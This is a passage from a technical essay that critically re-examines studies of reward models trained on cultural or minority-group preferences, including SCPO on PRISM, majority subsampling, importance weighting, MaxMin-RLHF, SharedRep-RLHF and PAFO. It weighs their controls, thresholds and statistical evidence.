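Two checks make it less likely that the peak at 0.7 is due to chance. Choosing the threshold from any six of the countries gives 0.7 every time, so testing that choice on the seventh gives the same average accuracy, 63.73%. But a threshold that came out well ahead by luck could pass this check too. Oh and colleagues also ran their tuned settings with three training seeds and got an average of 63.42%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run, although all three runs were tested on the same pairs.

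The constant β, which controls the weights, affects accuracy less. With the threshold at 0.7, average accuracy stayed between 63.4% and 63.8% for every tested value of β from 0.9 to 1.5.

Oh and colleagues call SCPO robust across thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, but its average accuracy varies by 18 points over that range. They attribute the poor results at low thresholds to insufficient data. But a shortage of data alone would leave the model near its starting accuracy of 58.55%, and at a threshold of 0.1 its accuracy was 13 points lower than that. It is more likely that training partially reversed the general model's rankings. Training on a random 11% of the pairs would distinguish the two explanations.

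The runs also may not be comparable because the main results and the threshold search report different averages for nominally the same settings. With a threshold of 0.5 and β at 1, the average is 62.72% in the main results and 60.98% in the threshold search. For Israel, the scores are 64.32% and 59.15%, a much larger gap than the variation of about half a point among the three runs behind the first score. The two experiments probably used different learning rates or other training settings.

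That matters for the reduction effect because the figures for all pairs come from the main results, while those for the selected arm come from the threshold search. If the random arm also used the search's settings, the selection effect is a fair comparison, but the reduction effect reflects both the loss of data and a change of settings. The 1.7-point discrepancy is twice the size of the reduction effect.

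### The gain over ordinary fine-tuning

A developer would normally compare SCPO with fine-tuning on all the pairs at equal weight, which averaged 62.12%. The selected and weighted pairs did 1.6 points better, or 1.3 points better using the average over three seeds. The results form a grid with one empty cell:

| Training pairs | Equal weights | SCPO weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.12 | 61.13 |
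| Random 58.45% | Not reported | 60.26 |
| Selected | 46.87 | 63.73 |

Moving from ordinary fine-tuning to SCPO takes three steps. Adding the weights lowers accuracy by 1.0 point, removing pairs at random lowers it by another 0.9, and replacing the random pairs with selected ones raises it by 3.5. More than half of the gain from selection offsets the losses from the first two steps.

The results don't include a random subset with equally weighted pairs, which would show how a simpler method performs at the same dataset size. If the weights reduce accuracy as much for the random subset as for the full dataset, the random subset would score about 61.2% without them, 2.5 points below SCPO.

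Without the weights, the selected pairs scored about 15 points below ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's appendix labels that result as using 58.45% of the data, but *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, the earlier draft, already reports the same score with a filter that kept about a third. The score probably comes from the stricter threshold of 0.5. If so, the grid also lacks a result for selected pairs at 0.7 with equal weights. Adding the weights raises accuracy by about 16 points at the stricter threshold but lowers it by one point on the full dataset. The weights seem useful mainly because they prevent the loss of accuracy that the filter would otherwise cause.

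Oh and colleagues conclude that SCPO's improvements come from choosing informative pairs, "not from data reduction or weighting alone". Their comparison supports this for weighted training with the OpenAssistant model, since neither the weights nor the smaller dataset raised average accuracy by itself. It is much weaker evidence that SCPO improves on ordinary fine-tuning. At the neighbouring thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, SCPO scored 0.4 points above and 0.2 points below ordinary fine-tuning, respectively.

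The paper also reports that SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning in six of the seven countries. To reach six, it has to count a country as a win if any of SCPO's three versions came out ahead:

| SCPO version | Countries where it beats ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 of 7 |
| Filter and weights, before tuning | 3 of 7 |
| Filter and weights, after tuning | 5 of 7 |
| Best of the three in each country | 6 of 7 |

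If all four methods were equally good, the best of the three versions would still beat ordinary fine-tuning in about three-quarters of countries, or five of the seven.

The largest gain for any country on PRISM, in Mexico, has a similar weakness. Before tuning, SCPO beat ordinary fine-tuning there by 6.7 points, or about eight of the 122 test pairs, but after tuning it led by only 2.5 points. Accuracy for Mexico is generally sensitive to small changes in the settings. It fell from 68.9% to 58.2% as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8.

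The paper's claim of up to 280% better data efficiency is the size of the full dataset divided by the size of the filtered one. Keeping 58.45% of the pairs gives 171%, and 280% corresponds to keeping about 36%, close to the third that remained after filtering with the Tülu 3 model. But the Tülu 3 models trained on filtered data were less accurate than those trained on all the pairs, so they didn't achieve the same result with less data. Training on fewer pairs didn't necessarily take less computation either, because the OpenAssistant runs had the same limit on updates with and without filtering.

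### Which rankings changed

On the disagreement subset, where the general model contradicts every label, the models trained on selected pairs averaged 28.98% accuracy and those trained on random pairs averaged 20.64%. Because the subset is circular, a higher score doesn't show that a model has learned anything, although Oh and colleagues say the result confirms that the filter identifies culturally distinctive preferences.

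Counting what happened on the remaining test pairs avoids part of this problem. The general model got 1,331 test pairs right and 933 wrong, with one apparent tie. The published percentages imply roughly these changes after fine-tuning:

| Training pairs | Errors corrected, of 933 | New errors, of 1,331 |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 250 | 178 |
| All, SCPO weights | 166 | 111 |
| Random 58.45%, SCPO weights | 185 | 156 |
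| Selected 58.45%, SCPO weights | 259 | 158 |

The selected pairs led to 74 more corrections than the random pairs and only two more new errors. If selection had only moved the models further from the general model at random, new errors would also have risen by more than two. This is the best evidence that the selected pairs taught the models something useful.

By contrast, roughly two-thirds of SCPO's lead over ordinary fine-tuning comes from preserving rankings that were already right. SCPO corrected only about nine more errors but introduced about 20 fewer. Preserving correct rankings fits the purpose of the weights better than that of the filter, which is supposed to find preferences that the general model lacks.

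A larger total weight can't explain why the selected pairs did better than the random ones, because the selected set's total weight is roughly a quarter lower. About 30% of the selected pairs have full weight, compared with 59% of the random pairs. Smaller updates that preserved more of the original model don't seem to explain it either, since training on the selected pairs changed about 417 rankings, compared with about 341 for the random pairs.

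The model may have learned less from each update on the random pairs. The filter would have removed about 42% of them because the general model already gave their labels a probability of 0.7 or more. A random batch of eight would include three or four such pairs on average, while the selected batches contained none. A longer run or a higher learning rate might therefore have improved the model trained on random pairs. Judging by the number of test pairs, each country has around 1,800 training pairs on average, so a full-length run would have repeated a random subset seven or eight times. Too few updates is thus a less likely explanation than a learning rate that suited the selected pairs better.

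### Tülu 3

With the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, filtering didn't help. The general model averaged 62.55% without any fine-tuning. Training on all the pairs gave 62.86% at equal weight and 63.01% with SCPO's weights. Adding the filter lowered the weighted result to 61.36%, or 61.79% after tuning, both below the general model's accuracy.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a larger model may overfit when it trains on fewer, filtered pairs. They did not test a random subset with Tülu 3, so the 1.7 points lost by adding the filter could come from having less data, selecting the wrong pairs, or both. The likely cause would be the size of the dataset if a random third of the pairs did equally badly, or the filter's choice of pairs if a random third scored about 63%.

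The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. SCPO's weights gained 0.15 points over ordinary fine-tuning, or about three test pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning added only 0.3 points to the general model, so any selection rule may have had little to improve.

Mexico again shows how fragile the country results are. Both general models got 63 of the 122 Mexican test pairs right. Fine-tuning on all the Mexican pairs raised the OpenAssistant model from 51.6% to 60.9%, and selection raised it further to 64.8%. But no version of Tülu 3 exceeded 53.6%. If the Mexican pairs contained a shared preference that was easy to learn, Tülu 3, the larger model, would probably have learned some of it too.

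Choosing a better general model affected accuracy about as much as anything done with the countries' data. Without any country-specific training, replacing the OpenAssistant model with Tülu 3 raised average accuracy by 4.0 points, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning of the OpenAssistant model did.

### Agreement with national surveys

Oh and colleagues also tested their models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The reward model scored each answer as a response to the question. The researchers compared these scores with the survey shares, using a measure that reaches 100% when the two distributions are identical. They also tested GPO (Group Preference Optimization), an earlier method that trains a separate module to predict a group's preferences.

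| Country | General model | GPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.04 | 83.16 | 92.57 |
| Australia | 82.10 | 82.78 | 81.76 |
| Mexico | 83.97 | 83.42 | 92.53 |
| Canada | 82.85 | 83.73 | 91.87 |
| Average | 82.99 | 83.27 | 89.68 |

The average gain over the general model is 6.7 points, but the test covers only four countries, all of them places where SCPO had the best results on PRISM. The survey data don't include South Africa, and the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there. For Israel, that was true in the earlier draft, which has the same survey results, but in the published paper the tuned version of SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.9 points.

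The results also don't include ordinary fine-tuning or a random subset. Training on any of a country's pairs might have produced the same improvement, so the comparison can't show that selection raised accuracy.

A model's accuracy on this measure may rise because the spread of its scores changed, even if the scores reflect a country's opinions no better. When the survey asked people in Mexico whether they approved of the United States re-establishing relations with Cuba, 54% approved, 24% disapproved and 22% didn't know or refused to answer. Suppose a softmax, the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several options, converts the scores into shares. A model that scores "approve" four points above each of the other two options then gives that answer a 96% share, but its agreement with the survey is only 55%, using base-2 logarithms. A model that scores all three options equally gets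 82% agreement, although its scores don't show which answer Mexicans prefer.

Oh and colleagues don't specify how they convert scores into shares, so it isn't clear how much this affects their results. SCPO's scores for Chile, Mexico and Canada all rose to about 92%, while Australia's didn't rise. This pattern is suspicious because a narrower spread of scores in three of the models could produce it without any country-specific learning. Comparing the order of the answers instead of their shares would avoid the problem, as would rescaling every model's scores to the same spread.

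### Country preferences or general corrections?

Even if selection raised accuracy, that wouldn't show that the selected pairs capture what is distinctive about a country. The OpenAssistant model makes many ordinary mistakes, and training on pairs that contradict it may help by correcting them. Oh and colleagues don't report testing the Chilean model on Canadian pairs, which would help separate the two explanations. If the model gained as much on those pairs as it does on Chilean ones, the training would have mostly fixed general errors, whereas if the gain disappeared, the preferences would probably be local.

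Other work with PRISM suggests that many learnable preferences are shared. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talk with several language models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences to the original model. Training that also adapted to each participant's earlier ratings added only a marginal gain. The experiment tested language models and individuals rather than reward models and countries, so a country's reward model could still benefit more from its own data.

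Using a different method, Raj found little sign of regional differences. For each of 1,394 participants, he fitted a line relating their ratings to the scores of a reward model trained on pooled PRISM pairs. People who didn't share the pooled preferences would tend to have flatter lines, because their ratings wouldn't rise with the scores. After correction for multiple tests, neither the slopes nor the intercepts differed significantly by region. However, regions are broader than countries, and a country could differ on particular subjects without changing the overall slope.

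## Can discarding or reweighting majority data help a small group?

The random subsets so far came from the whole dataset, so every group lost pairs in proportion to its size. Majority subsampling instead discards examples at random from the larger groups until they are as small as the smallest one. It requires knowing who belongs to which group, but no judgement about any individual example. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically how this can help a small group despite leaving less data to learn from.

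### How a larger sample moves the boundary

Suppose a classifier separates two classes using one measurement. The majority class has p examples centred to the left of zero, and the minority class has m examples centred equally far to the right. If the examples don't overlap, a maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway between the rightmost majority example and the leftmost minority example. Logistic regression, which uses the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model, approaches the same boundary if trained long enough.

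When data follow a bell curve, a larger sample tends to include more extreme values. The largest of 10,000 values is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the largest of 100. A majority class of 10,000 therefore extends further towards a minority class of 100 than the minority does towards it. This pushes the boundary between them towards the minority, so more new minority examples fall on the wrong side. Keeping only 100 majority examples makes the two tails equally long on average and moves the boundary back to the middle.

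For Gaussian data, Chaudhuri and colleagues put the shift at about

√(2 log(p/δ)) − √(2 log(m/δ)),

where δ is a small probability that the sample is unusual. With p = 10,000, m = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 4.94 − 3.90, or about 1.04 standard deviations. Strictly, that is the difference between the lengths of the two tails. Because the boundary lies halfway between the extremes, it should move only half as far, about 0.52, and the paper's one-dimensional theorem does include this factor of a half. Discarding half of all the examples at random wouldn't help, since p = 5,000 and m = 50 give a slightly larger difference of 1.08.

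The shift vanishes for uniform data because no value can lie beyond a fixed edge, and the largest value in each sample comes close to it. On an interval of length one, the largest of 100 values is on average 0.01 from the edge and the largest of 10,000 is 0.0001 from it, so there is almost no shift for subsampling to correct.

The theorems assume a linear classifier, training data that it can separate perfectly, and classes with the same symmetrical distribution around different means. For Gaussian data, the classes must also be far apart. In the example, each mean would be at least 4.94 standard deviations from the midpoint. At that minimum distance, moving the boundary by 0.52 standard deviations would raise the minority's error rate from about 0.4 in a million to about 5 in a million. The paper's two-dimensional guarantee for Gaussian classes also assumes a much smaller minority, with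 m equal to log p, or about nine examples here. It holds with probability 1 − 8δ, which is only 60% when δ is 0.05.

Chaudhuri and colleagues found much larger effects on real images. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, most birds appear on their usual background, so a classifier can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The theory for groups predicts that larger groups will shift the boundary towards this shortcut. Retraining a network's last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 63% to 88%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, it rose from 36% to 83%, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. Unlike uniform data, the networks' main features had tails, but the researchers claim only that their mechanism might contribute to the gains.

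### From classifiers to reward models

The result about unequal classes has no direct counterpart in reward models. Swapping the two responses in a preference pair reverses its label, so neither label has to be more common, and a constant added to every score cancels out when two scores are compared. The result about groups could still apply, because if most pairs come from one group, a reward model may rely on a feature that predicts that group's choices, such as length, and do badly for people who don't care about length.

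In Waterbirds, looking at the bird gives the right answer for every group, so balancing can help by removing a shortcut. But groups of people can want opposite things, and balancing can't make one score satisfy two groups that disagree. In the earlier example of 90 people who prefer response A and 10 who prefer B, discarding 80 of the majority's labels leaves 10 on each side. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, so the model no longer favours the majority, but it doesn't predict the minority's choice either.

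### Subsampling and reweighting compared

Instead of discarding majority examples, a researcher can give minority examples more influence. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the two approaches on two image datasets and two text datasets. They implemented reweighting by drawing minority examples more often, so that each training batch contained about as many examples from every group. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. These are the accuracies for the worst-served group:

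| Dataset | Ordinary training | Groups reweighted | Majority groups subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |

Both methods helped on every dataset, and the differences between them were within the variation between runs. Subsampling did this with very little data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. On CelebA and MultiNLI, subsampling kept 3% to 4% of the examples.

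The study has no random subset of the same size for comparison, but the smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain the result, because 224 random Waterbirds images would include only two or three from the smallest group.

Idrissi and colleagues found far smaller gains from balancing than Chaudhuri and colleagues report for the same two image datasets, mainly because ordinary training did much better in their experiments. They chose every method's settings, including when to stop training, by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Tuning alone may therefore provide much of the benefit of balancing.

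Reweighting depended much more on that tuning than subsampling did. When the researchers ruled out stopping training early and allowed only weak regularisation (a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small), average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting, 9.4 with ordinary training and 1.5 with subsampling. That left subsampling 13 points ahead of ordinary training and reweighting about two points ahead.

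### Why weights can lose their effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that, in networks without regularisation, the effect of weighting examples faded as training went on.

The shape of the loss explains why. Once a model fits an example well, the loss is close to e^(−g), where g is the margin by which the model favours the correct label (for a preference pair, the reward gap). Multiplying the loss by 9 gives

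9 × e^(−g) = e^(−(g − 2.2)),

so a weight of 9 has the same effect as making the margin 2.2 smaller. That matters a lot when margins are around 1. But a large network that already fits every training label can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores more extreme, and when margins reach 50, a difference of 2.2 hardly matters. For linear models, the boundary ends up where it leaves the most room between the closest examples on either side, whatever positive weights those examples have. Subsampling can still move that boundary, because it removes some of the closest examples altogether.

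*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect of importance weighting fades during training. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern in image classifiers, where the effect was clear early in training but later disappeared. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that penalising large parameters partly restores the effect, which makes sense because the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit.

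Most reward models probably don't train long enough to reach this stage, because preference labels are noisy and fitting all of them takes many passes through the data. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, adding SCPO's weights to strictly filtered pairs raised average accuracy by about 16 points, so the weights still had an effect. The risk is greater when a large model trains on the same few hundred pairs many times. Checking accuracy on the training pairs would show how close the model is to fitting them all.

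### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues argue that no single reward model can represent a mixed population. They prove that the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those that suit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the model's input features. For a group that supplies one pair in eleven, 1 − η is 0.91. Balancing two groups lowers it only to 0.5, so some mismatch remains.

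Their method trains several reward models instead. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains one language model with reinforcement learning, using at each step the reward model of the group that the language model currently serves worst.

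To show the problem with using a single reward model, the team trained one on different mixtures of data from two groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 58.8 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 56.8 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the model did worse than chance on the minority's preferences because it had learned the majority's conflicting ones. Making the groups equal in size raised accuracy for the minority by 28 points and lowered it for the majority by five points.

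Among these reward-model studies, the 1:1 row is the closest to a group-balanced random arm, but it probably doesn't show the effect of discarding majority data. Each group had 30 training users, so the natural way to get a 10:1 ratio is to keep all 30 majority users and only three minority users. The balanced model would then have trained on ten times as many minority users and the same number of majority users. The paper doesn't specify whether the total stayed fixed across ratios. Training on three users from each group would show how much balance helps without extra minority data.

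Results from the final language models are weaker evidence for training separate reward models. The full method raised the second group's win rate by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points on three datasets, compared with a single reward model trained on equal groups. Each test used only 50 prompts, so two points correspond to a single prompt.

### Sharing what the groups have in common

A separate reward model for a very small group has few pairs to learn from. To address this, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) splits the reward model into two parts. A shared layer, trained on everyone's pairs, reduces each response to a few common traits, and each group has its own weights for combining those traits into a score. If two groups both value correct answers but differ about length, the majority's pairs can help the model recognise correctness for the minority, whose own pairs determine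 how much length matters in its score.

For separate models, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs from the group. For the shared model, Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound that shrinks with the square root of the total number of pairs. For a group with 100 of 10,000 pairs, the shared model's bound would therefore be about ten times smaller, ignoring constants. This can't hold for arbitrarily small groups, because a group with no pairs provides no information about that group's weights.

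They tested both methods with simulated groups. On IMDb film reviews, the majority preferred short text, while the minority mainly wanted positive text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score for the final language model's responses:

| Minority share | IMDb: separate models | IMDb: shared layer | GSM8K: separate models | GSM8K: shared layer |
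|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped in every case where the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. On GSM8K, separate models did better at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough pairs of its own. But the separate models scored lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests large differences between training runs that the published error bars of about 0.003 don't capture.

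These results suggest that majority pairs can be worth keeping if the model has a separate place to store what differs between groups. The study doesn't test this directly, because it has no arm that discards majority pairs and no random subset of the same size. It also measures language models' responses instead of pair accuracy.

### PAFO: specialists first, then one model

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) report pair accuracy for each group. They first train a personalised reward model on everyone's pairs, with a user's identifier and some of that user's earlier choices as input. They then fine-tune a copy on the minority's pairs alone. Finally, they train one combined model to match the preference labels as well as the original model's probabilities on majority pairs and the fine-tuned copy's probabilities on minority pairs. The combined model needs no group labels after training.

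All the users were simulated. Personal-LLM has 100 users, each with preferences based on a different mixture of ten reward models' scores. The minority is the 15 users whose choices agree least with those of the others. DSP has 500 users, who each prefer one of five writing styles. Three of the styles are each preferred by 5% of users, and those users form the minority.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
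|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all pairs | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised, all pairs | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised, minority reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO improved on the personalised model for both groups, but its lead over reweighting is small. On Personal-LLM, it got only five more minority pairs right than reweighting did, out of 300 (15 users with 20 test pairs each).

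The reweighting was also very mild. Zhao and colleagues tried weights of 1.1 to 1.3 for minority pairs and, of those that improved the fairness measures, chose the one with the highest accuracy for the majority. A weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight from 15% to about 19%, and equal shares would require a weight of 5.7. A larger weight might have beaten PAFO for the minority while doing somewhat worse for the majority.

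The specialist was by far the best model for the minority. It was trained first on everyone's pairs, then finished training without any from the majority. This suggests that majority data can be useful early in training even when the minority benefits from leaving it out at the end. The study doesn't include a specialist trained only on minority pairs from the start, which would show how much the first stage contributed. It also has no size-matched or group-balanced random subset for comparison.

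### A random subset with the same group shares

A rule that scores preference pairs individually can unintentionally change the balance between groups in a pooled dataset. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 majority pairs and 1,000 minority pairs, and a filter keeps pairs that a general reward model predicts poorly. The model is less accurate on the minority's pairs, so the filter keeps 60% of them but only 30% of the majority's. The curated subset then has 2,700 majority pairs and 600 minority pairs, while a random subset of the same size would have about 2,970 and 330.

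The curated subset therefore contains nearly twice as many minority pairs as the random one, and might serve the minority better even if the filter chose no better than chance within each group. To separate the two effects, researchers can use a stratified random subset, G, with the groups as its strata. Here it would have 2,700 random majority pairs and 600 random minority pairs. With C for the curated subset and R for the plain random one,

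A(C) − A(R) = [A(G) − A(R)] + [A(C) − A(G)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the group shares, and the second is the effect of choosing particular pairs within each group. A filter that finds minority pairs without group labels is useful, but finding those pairs is different from finding the most informative pairs.

For reweighting, the equivalent control shuffles the weights within each group instead of across the whole dataset, so each group keeps its total weight.

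Majority subsampling is also worth including as a simple baseline. In this example, it would keep all 1,000 minority pairs and a random 1,000 majority pairs, making it smaller than the curated subset. If a reward model trained on it is as accurate for the minority as one trained on the curated subset, the filter's scores weren't needed.

Researchers should report all these comparisons separately for each group, because the overall result depends on who is in the test. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, moving from a ratio of 10:1 to equal groups raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on a test split equally between the two groups. Based on the same figures, average accuracy would fall from 68.9% to 67.1% in a population split 10:1.

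### Why one country's data are different

A reward model fine-tuned on one country's pairs has no majority group in its training data to discard. The full, curated and random sets contain only that country's pairs, so a random subset already has the right country shares, and the extra control would be identical to that subset. The argument about unequal tails doesn't apply directly either, because it concerns a boundary fitted to a large and a small group together.

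The majority influences a country's model through the general reward model that fine-tuning starts from. The last stage of training leaves out majority pairs, as it does for PAFO's minority specialist. SCPO's filter judges pairs one at a time and removes those that the general model already predicts. These pairs record the choices of people in the country, so removing them does not discard majority data.

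A filter could change the balance between majority and minority groups within a country, such as religious and irreligious participants. A random subset with matching shares of each group would then be useful within that country. But PRISM has only 60 or 70 participants from some countries, so many of these groups would consist of just a few people.
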